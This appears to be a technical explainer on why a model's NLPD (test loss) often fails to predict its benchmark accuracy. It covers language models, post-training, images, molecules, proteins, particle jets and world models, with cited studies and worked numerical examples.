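When every small model scores at chance, neither method has a trend in accuracy to fit. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GSM8K with the Delphi models, whose accuracy stays near zero below 10²² FLOPs. The two-stage method, using the bits per byte of the reference solutions as the intermediate score, forecast an accuracy of about zero for the largest model, an error of 16 to 24 points. The bits per byte kept improving as compute grew, but the second curve was fitted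 only to near-zero accuracies. Marin's forecast of the same model's NLPD on ordinary text had been within 0.2 percent.

Adding stronger models from outside the family to the second fit gave a good S-shaped curve. The forecasts were still poor because the largest Delphi model was near the steepest part of that curve, where small errors in bits per byte became large errors in accuracy. This remedy also fails when a developer's planned model will be stronger than any available model.

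The direct method can also overestimate accuracy. For the Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition, a curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted an accuracy near 100 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, but its true accuracy was 12 percent.

van Adrichem and colleagues' solution is to make the benchmark easier by a controlled amount. They show the model part of a worked solution, or hide a share of its words, or mix the model's predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. Accuracy then rises smoothly with the amount of help H, even for models that score near zero without it. They fit one curve to all the results,

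$$\mathrm{Acc}(C,H) = \max\!\big(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1\log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big),$$

and set H to zero to forecast accuracy on the original benchmark. F is a floor, A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve σ, and the β constants determine how much extra compute a given amount of help is worth.

The help has to reveal differences between the models. If the software gave the correct answer on half of the questions, every model with zero accuracy would score 50 percent, and the new scores would contain no more information than the old ones. A partial solution can reveal differences because a stronger model can make better use of it.

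Across several model families and three benchmarks, this method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. On GSM8K, a fit to Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs forecast the accuracy of the 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 points, while a direct fit was 13 points too low. Because results vary between training runs, the average error of these GSM8K forecasts was 3.3 points with several runs at most compute levels, but 10.2 points with only one run at each level. The method also requires reference solutions, and the version with the best GSM8K forecasts requires a stronger model with the same tokenizer.

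## Across different models, why can lower NLPD go with worse results?

Within one model family, more training compute tends to improve predictions on every kind of text, so NLPD and accuracy usually improve together. Models from different developers also differ in training text, design and post-training. Each of these differences can lower NLPD on ordinary text without improving benchmark accuracy, or raise benchmark accuracy while making NLPD worse.

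### Ranking 18 reasoning models

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 18 open models that reason at length before answering. The models had 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters and came from six base families with six post-training recipes. They measured each model's NLPD on 10 million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and its accuracy on six hard benchmarks. The rank correlation between low NLPD and high accuracy averaged only 0.36. If both scores were normally distributed, the model with the lower NLPD would be the more accurate one in about 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

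They then looked for a better predictor. Three stronger models wrote solutions to the benchmark problems, and software fed each solution through the 18 models. At each of the last 1,000 tokens, it recorded ten statistics of the model's probabilities. One was the ordinary NLPD term. Others included the rank of the true token, whether it was among the model's top few guesses, and the entropy of the model's distribution. Each statistic m was then averaged over the tokens t with weights w:

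$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

Suppose a model's first guess matches the solution on three easy tokens and misses on one hard token. Its plain average accuracy is 75 percent. With a weight of 0.1 on each easy token and 0.9 on the hard one, its weighted average is 0.3/1.2, or 25 percent. Eight weighting schemes, based on things like the model's uncertainty or how common the token is, gave 80 scores per model and benchmark.

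Patel and colleagues trained a weighted sum of the 80 scores to rank the models by accuracy on four benchmarks. They tested it on the other two and repeated this for all 15 possible test pairs. The table also gives the result for the best single score, picked in the same way.

| Benchmark | NLPD of web text | Best single score | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
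| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MMLU-Pro (computer science and engineering) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours the learned combination, because the ranker was trained on benchmark results, which NLPD does not use. In each trial, it was trained on 60 percent of the models and then ranked all 18, so its training data included most of the models' results on other benchmarks. With only 18 models, a rank correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the true figure for web text could be close to zero or above 0.6. The gap between 0.36 and 0.81 is still wide enough to show that the models' probabilities contain much more information about accuracy than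 their average NLPD does.

Measuring NLPD on expert solutions instead of web text did not help by itself. On MMLU-Pro, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.27 for expert solutions and 0.52 for web text. NLPD penalizes a model that would have worded a correct solution differently. The single score that Patel and colleagues' procedure picked most often was the share of tokens on which the model's first guess matched the expert's, with more weight on rare tokens. This score ignores how confident the model was, so a few confident errors cannot dominate it.

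Tokenizers probably distort the web-text ranking too, because Patel and colleagues describe the score as a loss over 10 million tokens and mention no conversion to bits per byte. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025), a study of how well 56 open models compress text, shows how much this can matter. On a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers, Llama-3.1-8B had a lower NLPD per token than Qwen3-8B (2.822 bits against 2.868). But the average token covered 4.11 bytes of text for Llama and 4.23 for Qwen3, so Qwen3 had the lower NLPD per byte (0.679 bits against 0.687). Tokenizers cannot explain the whole result, because 12 of Patel and colleagues' 18 models descend from Qwen2.5 or Qwen3, which have nearly the same tokenizer.

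The token statistics also helped to choose training data. Using existing models trained on 25 different text collections, Patel and colleagues tried to predict which collections would give a 1-billion-parameter model the highest benchmark accuracy. With their best score, they could use models with as few as 4 million parameters to pick the better of two collections more than 85 percent of the time, at about 1/100,000 of the large model's compute. Ranking the collections by the small models' own benchmark accuracy took about 10,000 times more compute to do as well.

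No single statistic was best for every purpose, however. For choosing data, the best was the share of tokens for which the true token was among the model's top five guesses, with common tokens weighted more heavily. Weighting rare tokens more heavily worked better for ranking the reasoning models. A developer therefore needs some benchmark results to know which statistic to trust.

### Controlled cases with one change at a time

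The 18 models differ in so many ways that their results cannot show what separates NLPD from accuracy. Experiments that change one part of the training are more informative. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found three cases in which models with the same pretraining NLPD did differently on later tasks:

- Models kept getting better at the tasks if training continued after the NLPD had stopped falling.
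- Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same NLPD.
- Models trained with a standard algorithm did better than models that the researchers had deliberately trained to reach the same NLPD but transfer badly.

The differences were clearest when the NLPD was already close to its minimum. Many parameter settings then predict the text equally well, and the training algorithm determines which one the model ends up with. Some of these settings are easier to adapt to a new task than others.

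Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that the weight decay strength with the lowest NLPD can be the wrong choice for a model that will be fine-tuned. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, and its usual default strength is 0.1. Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths, then fine-tuned each one on reasoning problems, common-sense questions and safety examples. The table gives the best strength they tried for each purpose.

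| Design and size | Tokens per parameter | Lowest NLPD after pretraining | Best reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the setting with the lowest NLPD was not the best after fine-tuning. In the last group, the NLPD was 2.609 nats with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, yet both models with higher NLPD did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks. With Hoffmann's constants, training on only a third of the text would raise NLPD by about 0.098 nats at this size, so the gap between the lowest and highest NLPD is large.

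Han and colleagues suggest that strong weight decay keeps a model easier to change. A simple classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the internal representations of their high-decay models, and these models fitted their training text less closely. Lower NLPD still tended to go with better results overall, though each group had at most ten models. Han and colleagues warn that for very large models, or models trained for much longer, a lower NLPD may matter more than ease of fine-tuning.

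The evidence from model design is weaker, because it shows lower loss bringing no overall gain rather than worse results. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) trained two models with 3 billion parameters on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 512 layers and the other with 128 layers that were twice as wide. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss, but the two averaged 52.2 and 52.3 percent over 14 benchmarks. The wide model was better on HellaSwag (65.9 against 64.9 percent) and the deep one on GSM8K (38.1 against 35.3).

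Chen and Wei also compared the standard design with KEEL, their new way of connecting the layers of very deep networks. At a low learning rate, KEEL had a slightly higher training loss but averaged 50.5 percent across the benchmarks, against 49.5 for the standard design. Essentially all of this lead comes from three benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and two sets of Chinese exam questions. Chen and Wei trained each model once and report the loss on training text, so the one-point difference is only weak evidence.

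### What an average over all tokens hides

Because NLPD averages over all tokens, a tiny gain on ordinary text can outweigh a large loss on the few tokens that matter for a hard benchmark. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a multistep calculation. Model E's NLPD is 2 nats higher than Model F's on these tokens but 0.02 nats lower on all the others. Its average NLPD is still lower by 0.018 nats, about the gain from doubling the compute of a 100-billion-parameter model under Hoffmann's constants. But Model F gives the right token in the calculations 7.4 times as much probability as Model E, so Model E would do much worse on a mathematics test.

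A case like this is unlikely within one family but can easily arise between families. Adding news articles to the training text and removing mathematics will produce a model like Model E, and doing the opposite will produce one like Model F.

The choice of test text can favour one family for the same reason. Yuan and colleagues scored 11 model families on five collections of text, using a measure that combines NLPD, token length and the compute needed to run the model. Llama 3 came second on computer code, third on English text from PDF files and last on Chinese web pages. Part of this variation comes from its tokenizer, and they found that the tokenizer had the largest influence on their measure. A ranking on English text would still mislead someone choosing a model for Chinese documents.

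### Post-training raises the NLPD of ordinary text

Post-training can raise a model's accuracy and its NLPD at the same time, so that one measure improves while the other gets worse. Yuan and colleagues compared models before and after it, and found that it made them worse at predicting plain text. They do not give the NLPDs directly, but their formula makes it possible to recover them. Their measure, information capacity, is

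$$\mathrm{IC} = \frac{S - \mathrm{NLPD} + b}{\log_2 F},$$

where S is the average size of a token in bits of uncompressed text, F is the number of FLOPs needed to process a token, and b is a constant. For Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, S is 32.94, b is −24 and log₂ F is 35.9. The information capacity fell from 0.1763 for the base model to 0.1600 for the post-trained one, so the NLPD rose from 2.61 to 3.20 bits per token, or by 0.41 nats.

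The post-trained Seed-OSS scores 0.78 bits per byte, while the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, with about a twentieth of the parameters, scores 0.77 on the same collection. Measured by NLPD on ordinary text, post-training removed nearly all the advantage of Seed-OSS's size, although post-training is meant to make a model more useful.

Yuan and colleagues found larger losses in recent models and attribute them to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. Before releasing a model, developers usually also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on sample answers, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two methods.

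*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) separates the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on accuracy, though not on NLPD. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered accuracy on six general benchmarks by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model left it almost unchanged. Some of the damage that Yuan and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning may therefore come from supervised fine-tuning on sample answers.

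Reinforcement learning can still raise the NLPD of good solutions. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked how probable a base model's own solutions remained as it was trained this way. Correct and incorrect solutions both became steadily less probable, while the model increasingly wrote solutions that were already likely under the base model.

For example, suppose a problem has ten correct solutions and a base model writes each one with probability 0.04, so it is right 40 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it writes one of them with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.001, so it is right 91 percent of the time. If human authors use all ten solutions equally often, the average negative log probability of a human solution rises from 3.2 to 6.2 nats, which means the model has become worse at predicting how people solve the problem.

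The same conflict affects how developers prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes a stage of training on reasoning text between pretraining and reinforcement learning. At every length and learning rate tested, this stage raised the NLPD on both of the original pretraining collections and lowered the average score on five general benchmarks. Even the setting that gave the best accuracy after reinforcement learning had these effects, so a developer who chose by NLPD would have skipped the stage. Mixing the reasoning text into pretraining preserved both the NLPD and the benchmark average better.

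### When part of the training compute is reinforcement learning

Plotting NLPD against training compute assumes that all the compute goes into predicting text, which isn't true of models trained with reinforcement learning. Suppose one developer uses 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to pretrain a 100-billion-parameter model, and another uses the same total, half for pretraining and half for reinforcement learning. By Hoffmann's constants, the smaller pretraining budget raises the second model's NLPD by only about 0.02 nats. Post-training raises it further, and if the increase is as large as it was for Seed-OSS, the second model's final NLPD is about 0.4 nats higher than the first's. Despite its far worse NLPD, the second model may well be better at solving problems.

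Plotting NLPD at the end of pretraining against pretraining compute alone avoids the confusion, but it leaves out the effects of later training. A plot of accuracy after reinforcement learning needs a horizontal axis that includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning compute, and the accuracy also depends on how the developer divided compute between the two.

Pretraining NLPD helps predict the reward level at which reinforcement learning starts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted two formulas to results from 36 runs. One gives the reward at a reference point as a function of the pretraining NLPD, and the other gives the rate of improvement as a function of the model's size and the number of pretraining tokens. In tests that left out one run at a time, the reward at the reference point was easier to predict than the rate of improvement. Forecasts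 were worse with an NLPD predicted from size and tokens than with the measured one.

The base model's pass@k is another useful signal. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, base models that solved more test problems within k attempts generally solved more after reinforcement learning. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a paper on training robots, cites a study by Kang and colleagues in which pass@k with many attempts predicted the final result better than the fine-tuned model's accuracy did. This makes sense because training can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes finds, and many attempts are more likely to reveal a rare success.

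Using more compute at answering time raises accuracy without changing the model's parameters, so its NLPD stays the same. If a model picks the right one of two options 60 percent of the time, and its attempts are independent, the majority answer from 15 attempts is right 79 percent of the time. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

Reasoning before answering has a similar effect, and it also makes the NLPD of an answer hard to define. The probability that a reasoning model ends with the correct answer a to a question x is

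$$p(a\mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x, r),$$

where r runs over every chain of reasoning that the model could write. Nobody can add up that many terms. The probability of answering correctly straight away is easy to compute but describes a different use of the model. It could be 5 percent, an NLPD of 3.0 nats, for a model that is right 90 percent of the time after reasoning.

### Accuracy attainable with a given pretraining budget

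Since post-training varies so much, a developer may want to know what accuracy a pretraining budget makes possible, whatever the NLPD. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 7,000 released models. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of the scores:

$$q(C) = y_0 + A\,\sigma(a + \beta\log_{10} C).$$

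C is the pretraining compute of the base model, σ is the logistic function, and the other constants are fitted. About 98 percent of the post-trained models built with compute C should score below q(C). To place the curve there, the fit penalizes a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it. Zhang and colleagues use a high percentile instead of the maximum because the highest scores include many outliers.

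| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable accuracy at 10²⁴ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 83% |
| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad professional knowledge | 56% |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | 54% |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning about short stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

The curves for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR were stable. When Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and tested them on the next, the share of models under the curve was within 2 points of 98 percent. The MATH curve kept moving up. In a separate fit by size and release date, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3 percent for the earliest models to 94 percent for the latest. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 percent. The 54 percent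 for MATH in the table is therefore well below what models with recent post-training can reach.

Base models show the same division. They scored close to the curve for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Pretraining compute is a fairly good guide to knowledge, which post-training adds little to, but a poor guide to mathematical ability. NLPD probably has the same limits, because it measures the result of pretraining.

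These curves describe the models that people chose to build and release, so a new training method could produce models above them. The horizontal axis also leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning. Some of the rise on MATH could come from leaked test problems, although Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of a leak in AIME 2025 scores. Models released after that competition did slightly better on it than expected from their scores on a set of older MATH problems, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

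### Models whose NLPD outsiders cannot measure

Many of the strongest models do not appear in comparisons of NLPD because many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal token probabilities. Patel and colleagues' method has the same limitation. A closed model can write the expert solutions, but the software needs the full probabilities of each model it ranks.

Even among downloadable models, Yuan and colleagues could not score the base versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Microsoft's Phi-4 and some of the Qwen3 models, because the developers released only the post-trained versions. Scores for those versions would have reflected both the quality of the pretraining and the damage from post-training, which varies between developers.

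Outsiders often do not know the training compute of closed models either. Zhang and colleagues fitted a GPQA curve to closed models that Epoch AI had tested, but they could include only those with known compute.

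## Do the same rules hold for images, molecules and measurements?

The same rules hold in part. The NLPD of models of images, video and particle collisions falls smoothly as the models grow, much as it does for text. But the NLPD of continuous data depends on the units of measurement, and a model can lower it without limit by concentrating density on values that repeat exactly. Lower NLPD is closely linked to better task results for particle jets and less closely for images, and for some molecules and proteins it is linked to worse results.

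### Units and spikes

Suppose a model predicts people's heights with a normal distribution that has a mean of 1.70 metres and a standard deviation of 0.07 metres. The density at the mean is 5.7 per metre, so a person of exactly that height has a negative log density of −1.74 nats. If heights are measured in centimetres, the density is 0.057 per centimetre and the same person's negative log density is 2.86 nats. If heights follow this distribution, the average NLPD is −1.24 nats in metres and 3.36 nats in centimetres. For any model, switching from metres to centimetres adds ln 100, or about 4.61 nats.

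Multiplying the data by a constant a adds ln a to the NLPD of each measurement. This shift cancels when two models predict the same data in the same units, so the difference between their NLPDs is meaningful, but the sign of an NLPD and percentage changes in it are not. A pure power law such as Kaplan's cannot hold in every unit, because it is no longer a pure power law once a constant is added, whereas Hoffmann's form can hold in any unit because its constant term absorbs the shift.

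A transformation that is not a simple rescaling, such as taking logarithms, changes the log density by a different amount at each data point, so researchers have to convert the densities point by point before comparing models. *Tips for Training Likelihood Models* (2019), a tutorial on image models, advises calculating pixel densities on the original scale of 0 to 256. A model with an NLPD of 3 bits per colour value on that scale would have an NLPD of −5 bits if the pixels ran from 0 to 1.

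Repeated values cause a worse problem. Suppose a sensor reports whole numbers from 0 to 255, all equally likely. A model that puts an equal block of density, of width w, at each number has an NLPD of ln(256w). This is 5.55 nats for a width of 1, −1.36 for 0.001 and −8.27 for a millionth. Narrowing the blocks keeps lowering the NLPD but doesn't make the model any better at predicting the next reading.

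A model can lower its NLPD without limit even if only some of the values repeat. If a tenth of daily rainfall records are exactly zero, a model can put a narrow spike of probability density at zero, and every tenfold narrowing of the spike lowers the average NLPD by 0.23 nats. Deshpande and colleagues report that this weakness had already been described by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, whose competition helped to establish NLPD.

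### Added noise and bits per dimension

The usual remedy for image data is to add a random number between 0 and 1 to every whole-number pixel value. The noisy values spread evenly over each interval, so a narrow spike misses nearly all of them. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give a proof that the resulting score is meaningful. Let q be the model's density, x an original value and u the noise. The density that the model places on the whole interval above x is a proper probability, Q(x), and

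$$-\int_0^1 \ln q(x+u)\,du \;\ge\; -\ln\int_0^1 q(x+u)\,du \;=\; -\ln Q(x).$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, as with the bound for diffusion models. The score on noisy data is therefore an upper bound on the NLPD of a model of the original whole numbers, and that NLPD cannot on average fall below the entropy of those numbers.

Some models learn what noise to add, which makes the bound tighter. *Tips for Training Likelihood Models* points out that their scores are not comparable with those of models that use uniform noise. It proposes letting researchers train with any noise but evaluating every model with the same tight bound.

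A model can also assign a probability to each of the 256 possible values directly. This needs no noise, but as with words, probability placed on values near the correct one does not improve the score.

Researchers report image scores in bits per dimension, the total negative log probability in bits divided by the number of values in the image. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, each stored in 8 bits. In 2019 the best model of CIFAR-10, a collection of such images, scored 2.80 bits per dimension, or 1,075 bytes per image. PNG needed 5.87 and WebP 4.61.

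Not every image model has an NLPD that anyone can calculate.

| Kind of model | How it works | NLPD |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Predicts one colour value at a time | Exact |
| Normalizing flow | Turns simple random numbers into an image by reversible steps | Exact density, and a bound for whole-number pixels |
| Variational autoencoder, diffusion model | Generates an image from hidden variables or by removing noise in steps | Upper bound (the ELBO) |
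| Energy-based model | Gives each image a score that does not sum to 1 over all images | Unknown up to a constant |
| Generative adversarial network | Turns random numbers into an image with one network | None |

For models without a likelihood, researchers once generated samples, centered a narrow normal distribution on each, and computed the log-likelihood of test images under the resulting mixture. Theis and colleagues showed that this estimate is unreliable. On small images of handwritten digits, a crude model that clusters the training images scored 313 nats, higher than the 243 nats for samples from the true distribution.

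### Likelihood and sample quality

A good NLPD does not guarantee good pictures. Theis and colleagues use an argument by van den Oord and Dambre about a mixture that draws each image from a good model p with probability 0.01 and from white noise q otherwise. Then 99 percent of its samples are noise. But its density is at least 0.01 p(x), so

$$-\ln\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\big] \;\le\; -\ln p(x) + \ln 100.$$

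If a mixture samples from a good image model 1 percent of the time and from noise otherwise, its NLPD is at most 4.61 nats per image worse than the good model's. On a 32 × 32 colour image that is 0.002 bits per dimension, while the total scores of different models can differ by thousands of nats. Similarly, a language model that wrote gibberish for 99 percent of documents and otherwise matched a good model would score at most 0.005 nats per token worse on 1,000-token documents.

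A model can also make convincing pictures but have a very poor NLPD on new images, for example by storing its training images and reproducing them with imperceptible noise. If this lookup table replaces the white noise in the mixture with a good model, the samples are realistic 99 percent of the time and NLPD rises by the same 4.61 nats. If the stored images are slightly altered, looking at samples cannot reveal the copying.

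Theis and colleagues argue that likelihood can still be useful, because a model can produce terrible samples from scratch and be excellent at filling in or classifying images. Suppose their mixture of a good model and white noise must fill in the bottom half of a real image from the top half, or classify the image. The good model typically gives a real image a vastly higher density than white noise does, so the good model gets nearly all the weight in the answer. Theis and colleagues recommend testing a model directly on its intended use.

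### Scaling laws for images and video

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether Kaplan's scaling laws extend beyond text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), they trained Transformers on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems. In every domain, NLPD followed a power law plus a constant. The table gives their fits to training compute. A token is one colour value for images and a compressed code for video.

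| Data | Irreducible term (nats per token) | Exponent of the reducible part |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 |
| Images, 16 × 16 | 2.64 | 0.16 |
| Images, 32 × 32 | 2.21 | 0.10 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Doubling the compute lowers the reducible part of the NLPD by 12 percent for the smallest images and 7 percent for the largest. The irreducible part per colour value falls with resolution, probably because neighbouring pixels become more alike, while the irreducible part per image rises from 602 to 6,806 nats. NLPD is therefore not comparable between resolutions, either per colour value or per image.

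On 8 × 8 images, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the fitted irreducible loss, and Henighan and colleagues call them nearly perfect models of these images. A fitted irreducible loss can be a poor estimate of entropy, as Li and Maddison found for text, but here the models were already close to it, so the extrapolation was short.

They then fine-tuned the 32 × 32 models to classify the labelled photographs in ImageNet. The classification loss kept falling as a power law in model size, even where the generative NLPD was levelling off. Evidently, the models were still learning about what the pictures show as NLPD made its last small reductions. A flattening NLPD curve is therefore weak evidence that larger models have stopped improving at other tasks.

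In one case, larger models had a worse NLPD but higher accuracy than some smaller ones on two kinds of probability question that were harder than the training problems. Confident errors can cause this.

The best division of compute also depends on the measure. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained Transformers to predict images pixel by pixel, with 35 runs at each of three resolutions. Besides NLPD, they measured the accuracy of a simple ImageNet classifier that used the model's internal activations, and the quality of the bottom half of images that the model completed from the top half. They measured quality by Fréchet distance, which compares the features of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better).

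For 32 × 32 images, the amount of training data that gave the lowest NLPD grew as compute to the power 0.45. The exponent was 0.44 for classification and 0.51 for completion. A developer who used NLPD to divide compute between model size and training data would come close to the best classifier but train the completion model on too little data. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the best classifier is projected to have 40 billion parameters and 4.1 billion training images, and the best completion model 10 billion parameters and 16.4 billion images. That is almost 3,000 times the compute of the largest run in the study.

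Their forecasts were very accurate when they extrapolated less far. For models trained with five times the compute used in the fits, they predicted an accuracy of 46.39 percent and a Fréchet distance of 244, and the trained models reached 46.41 percent and 240. They forecast the task scores directly, without using NLPD.

Predicting pixels is also an inefficient way to learn classification. Yan, Liang and colleagues project that a pixel-predicting model would reach about 80 percent accuracy at 10²⁴ FLOPs. DINO, which learns image features without modelling pixel probabilities, reaches comparable accuracy with about 5,000 times less compute.

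### Molecules

Chemical language models train on molecules written as strings of symbols for atoms and bonds. Chemists use them to predict properties such as toxicity or solubility, for which measurements are scarce. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026) trained models with 60,000 to 204 million parameters on up to 42 billion tokens. The models predicted hidden symbols from the symbols on both sides, so the loss is an NLPD of the hidden symbols, not of whole molecules.

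This loss fell whenever the researchers increased model size, data or compute. They tested the models on 36 property-prediction tasks, both by fine-tuning the whole model and by fitting a linear predictor to its frozen activations. Larger models usually did better in both tests. More data helped up to 2.7 billion tokens, after which the gains shrank and some results got worse.

Longer training was the clearest case in which a lower loss did not bring better results. Sagawa and Kojima saved 17 copies of a model with 4.9 million parameters during four passes over the same data. The loss fell throughout, but results after fine-tuning levelled off early, and results with the linear predictor tended to get worse. The best results came before the end of the first pass. On 26 of the 36 tasks, copies with a lower loss tended to have worse linear predictors.

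The 26 tasks are not independent evidence, because 24 of the 36 are quantum-chemistry calculations and all the copies come from one model size. Still, the pattern is the opposite of what Liu, Xie and colleagues saw in language models, which kept improving at later tasks after their NLPD had stopped falling.

Sagawa and Kojima also measured the loss on the molecules in the benchmark, and it fell too, so a mismatch between the training and test molecules does not by itself explain the failure. The models got better at predicting the symbols in those molecules without getting better at predicting their properties. A measure based on the curvature of the loss, which had predicted transfer in language models, also failed to predict it here.

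### Proteins

A protein language model assigns a probability to a sequence of amino acids. Biologists use it to predict the effects of mutations, based on the idea that evolution keeps sequences that work, so a working variant should be more probable than a broken one. They test this by comparing the model's probabilities with laboratory measurements of each variant's fitness, meaning how well it works. They use the model's likelihood directly as the prediction, without further training.

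*ProGen2* (2022), a study of a family of protein models, found that perplexity improved steadily with size, but fitness prediction was best at 764 million parameters and got worse in the two larger models. *protein lms* (2026), a blog post, summarizes a 2025 analysis by Pascal Notin that found the same pattern in several families, with performance levelling off after about 1 billion parameters and declining after 5 billion. Simple methods that combined related sequences with the protein's three-dimensional structure outperformed the billion-parameter models.

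The larger models describe the sequences in the databases better, but the databases don't directly record fitness. A sequence can be common because it works well, or because it has many relatives that biologists have sequenced. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, found that predictions were best when the model's probabilities matched the patterns of variation among a protein's evolutionary relatives. For most proteins this happened when the model gave the sequence a moderate likelihood rather than the highest. One plausible reason is that a model that is nearly certain of the natural sequence gives every mutation a tiny probability, and the differences between those probabilities may be a poor guide to which mutations are harmful.

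Larger models can still do better, since ProGen2's largest versions had advantages in certain cases. More data may also help. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* compared models trained on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024 and found no sign of saturation in predicting protein function, though performance did not improve every year.

### Particle jets

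In particle physics, NLPD was a good guide to the quality of generated samples. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on jets, which are narrow sprays of particles from collisions, recorded at the Large Hadron Collider. They converted each particle to one of 32,768 tokens. They then compared 50,000 jets generated by each model with 50,000 real ones on five properties, including the jet's mass and its number of particles, and summarized the comparison with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are.

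Across nine models, from 25,000 to 85 million parameters, the distance fell steadily as NLPD fell. By the fitted formulas, NLPD fell only 0.7 percent, from 7.246 to 7.195 nats per token, while the distance shrank more than fivefold, from about 0.050 to 0.009. Two samples of real jets differ by 0.0087, so the largest model's jets were almost indistinguishable from real ones on these five properties.

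The range is small because most of the NLPD is irreducible. A model that gave every token the same probability would score ln 32,768, or 10.40 nats, and the fitted floor is 7.19 nats. Amram and colleagues call the gap of 3.2 nats the learnable window. The window is 8.7 nats for Hoffmann's text models, which have a vocabulary of similar size. Even the smallest jet model covered 98.4 percent of its window.

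This left little to measure when Amram and colleagues varied the amount of data or compute. The NLPD curves were nearly flat, and differences between repeated runs were often as large as the gains. Quantum processes make jets partly random, and the particles are usually listed from highest to lowest momentum, which is not the order in which they formed. The team also suspects that its tokens may be finer than the detector's resolution. Splitting every token into two equally likely halves would add ln 2 to the floor, just as a smaller unit does.

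Other researchers have found that models trained to classify jets keep improving with scale. Rare kinds of jet may explain the difference. They make up about 0.5 percent of this dataset, so learning them well would hardly change the average NLPD, but a classifier has to recognize them.

### Visual world models

A world model predicts the result of an action, so software can plan by trying actions in the model first. In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested such models on MechanismGrid, a simple grid world in which hidden rules change the effect of each command, for example by rotating every move by 90 degrees. The models were trained on single rules and tested on unseen pairs of rules. Before each test, the model received up to 256 examples of actions and their results, from which it could infer the rules.

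At each of 14 compute budgets, the researchers kept the model with the lowest training loss. With 256 examples, its accuracy in predicting the next state rose from 30.5 percent at the smallest budget to 69.1 percent at the largest. Without examples it rose only to 34.6 percent, so most of the gain came from better use of the examples. The prediction error on the unseen pairs fell and then rose at high compute, although the error on the training data kept falling overall.

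The error here is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual next image in the model's own internal coordinates, not a likelihood. Squared error corresponds to the NLPD of a normal distribution with a fixed variance, so it also depends on units, and here each model learns its own scale. If one model's coordinates are twice as large as another's, its squared error is four times as large for equally good predictions, so comparing errors between models is risky. But at five of six model sizes, the test error also rose late in a single model's training while the training error fell, which suggests real overfitting to the rule combinations seen in training.

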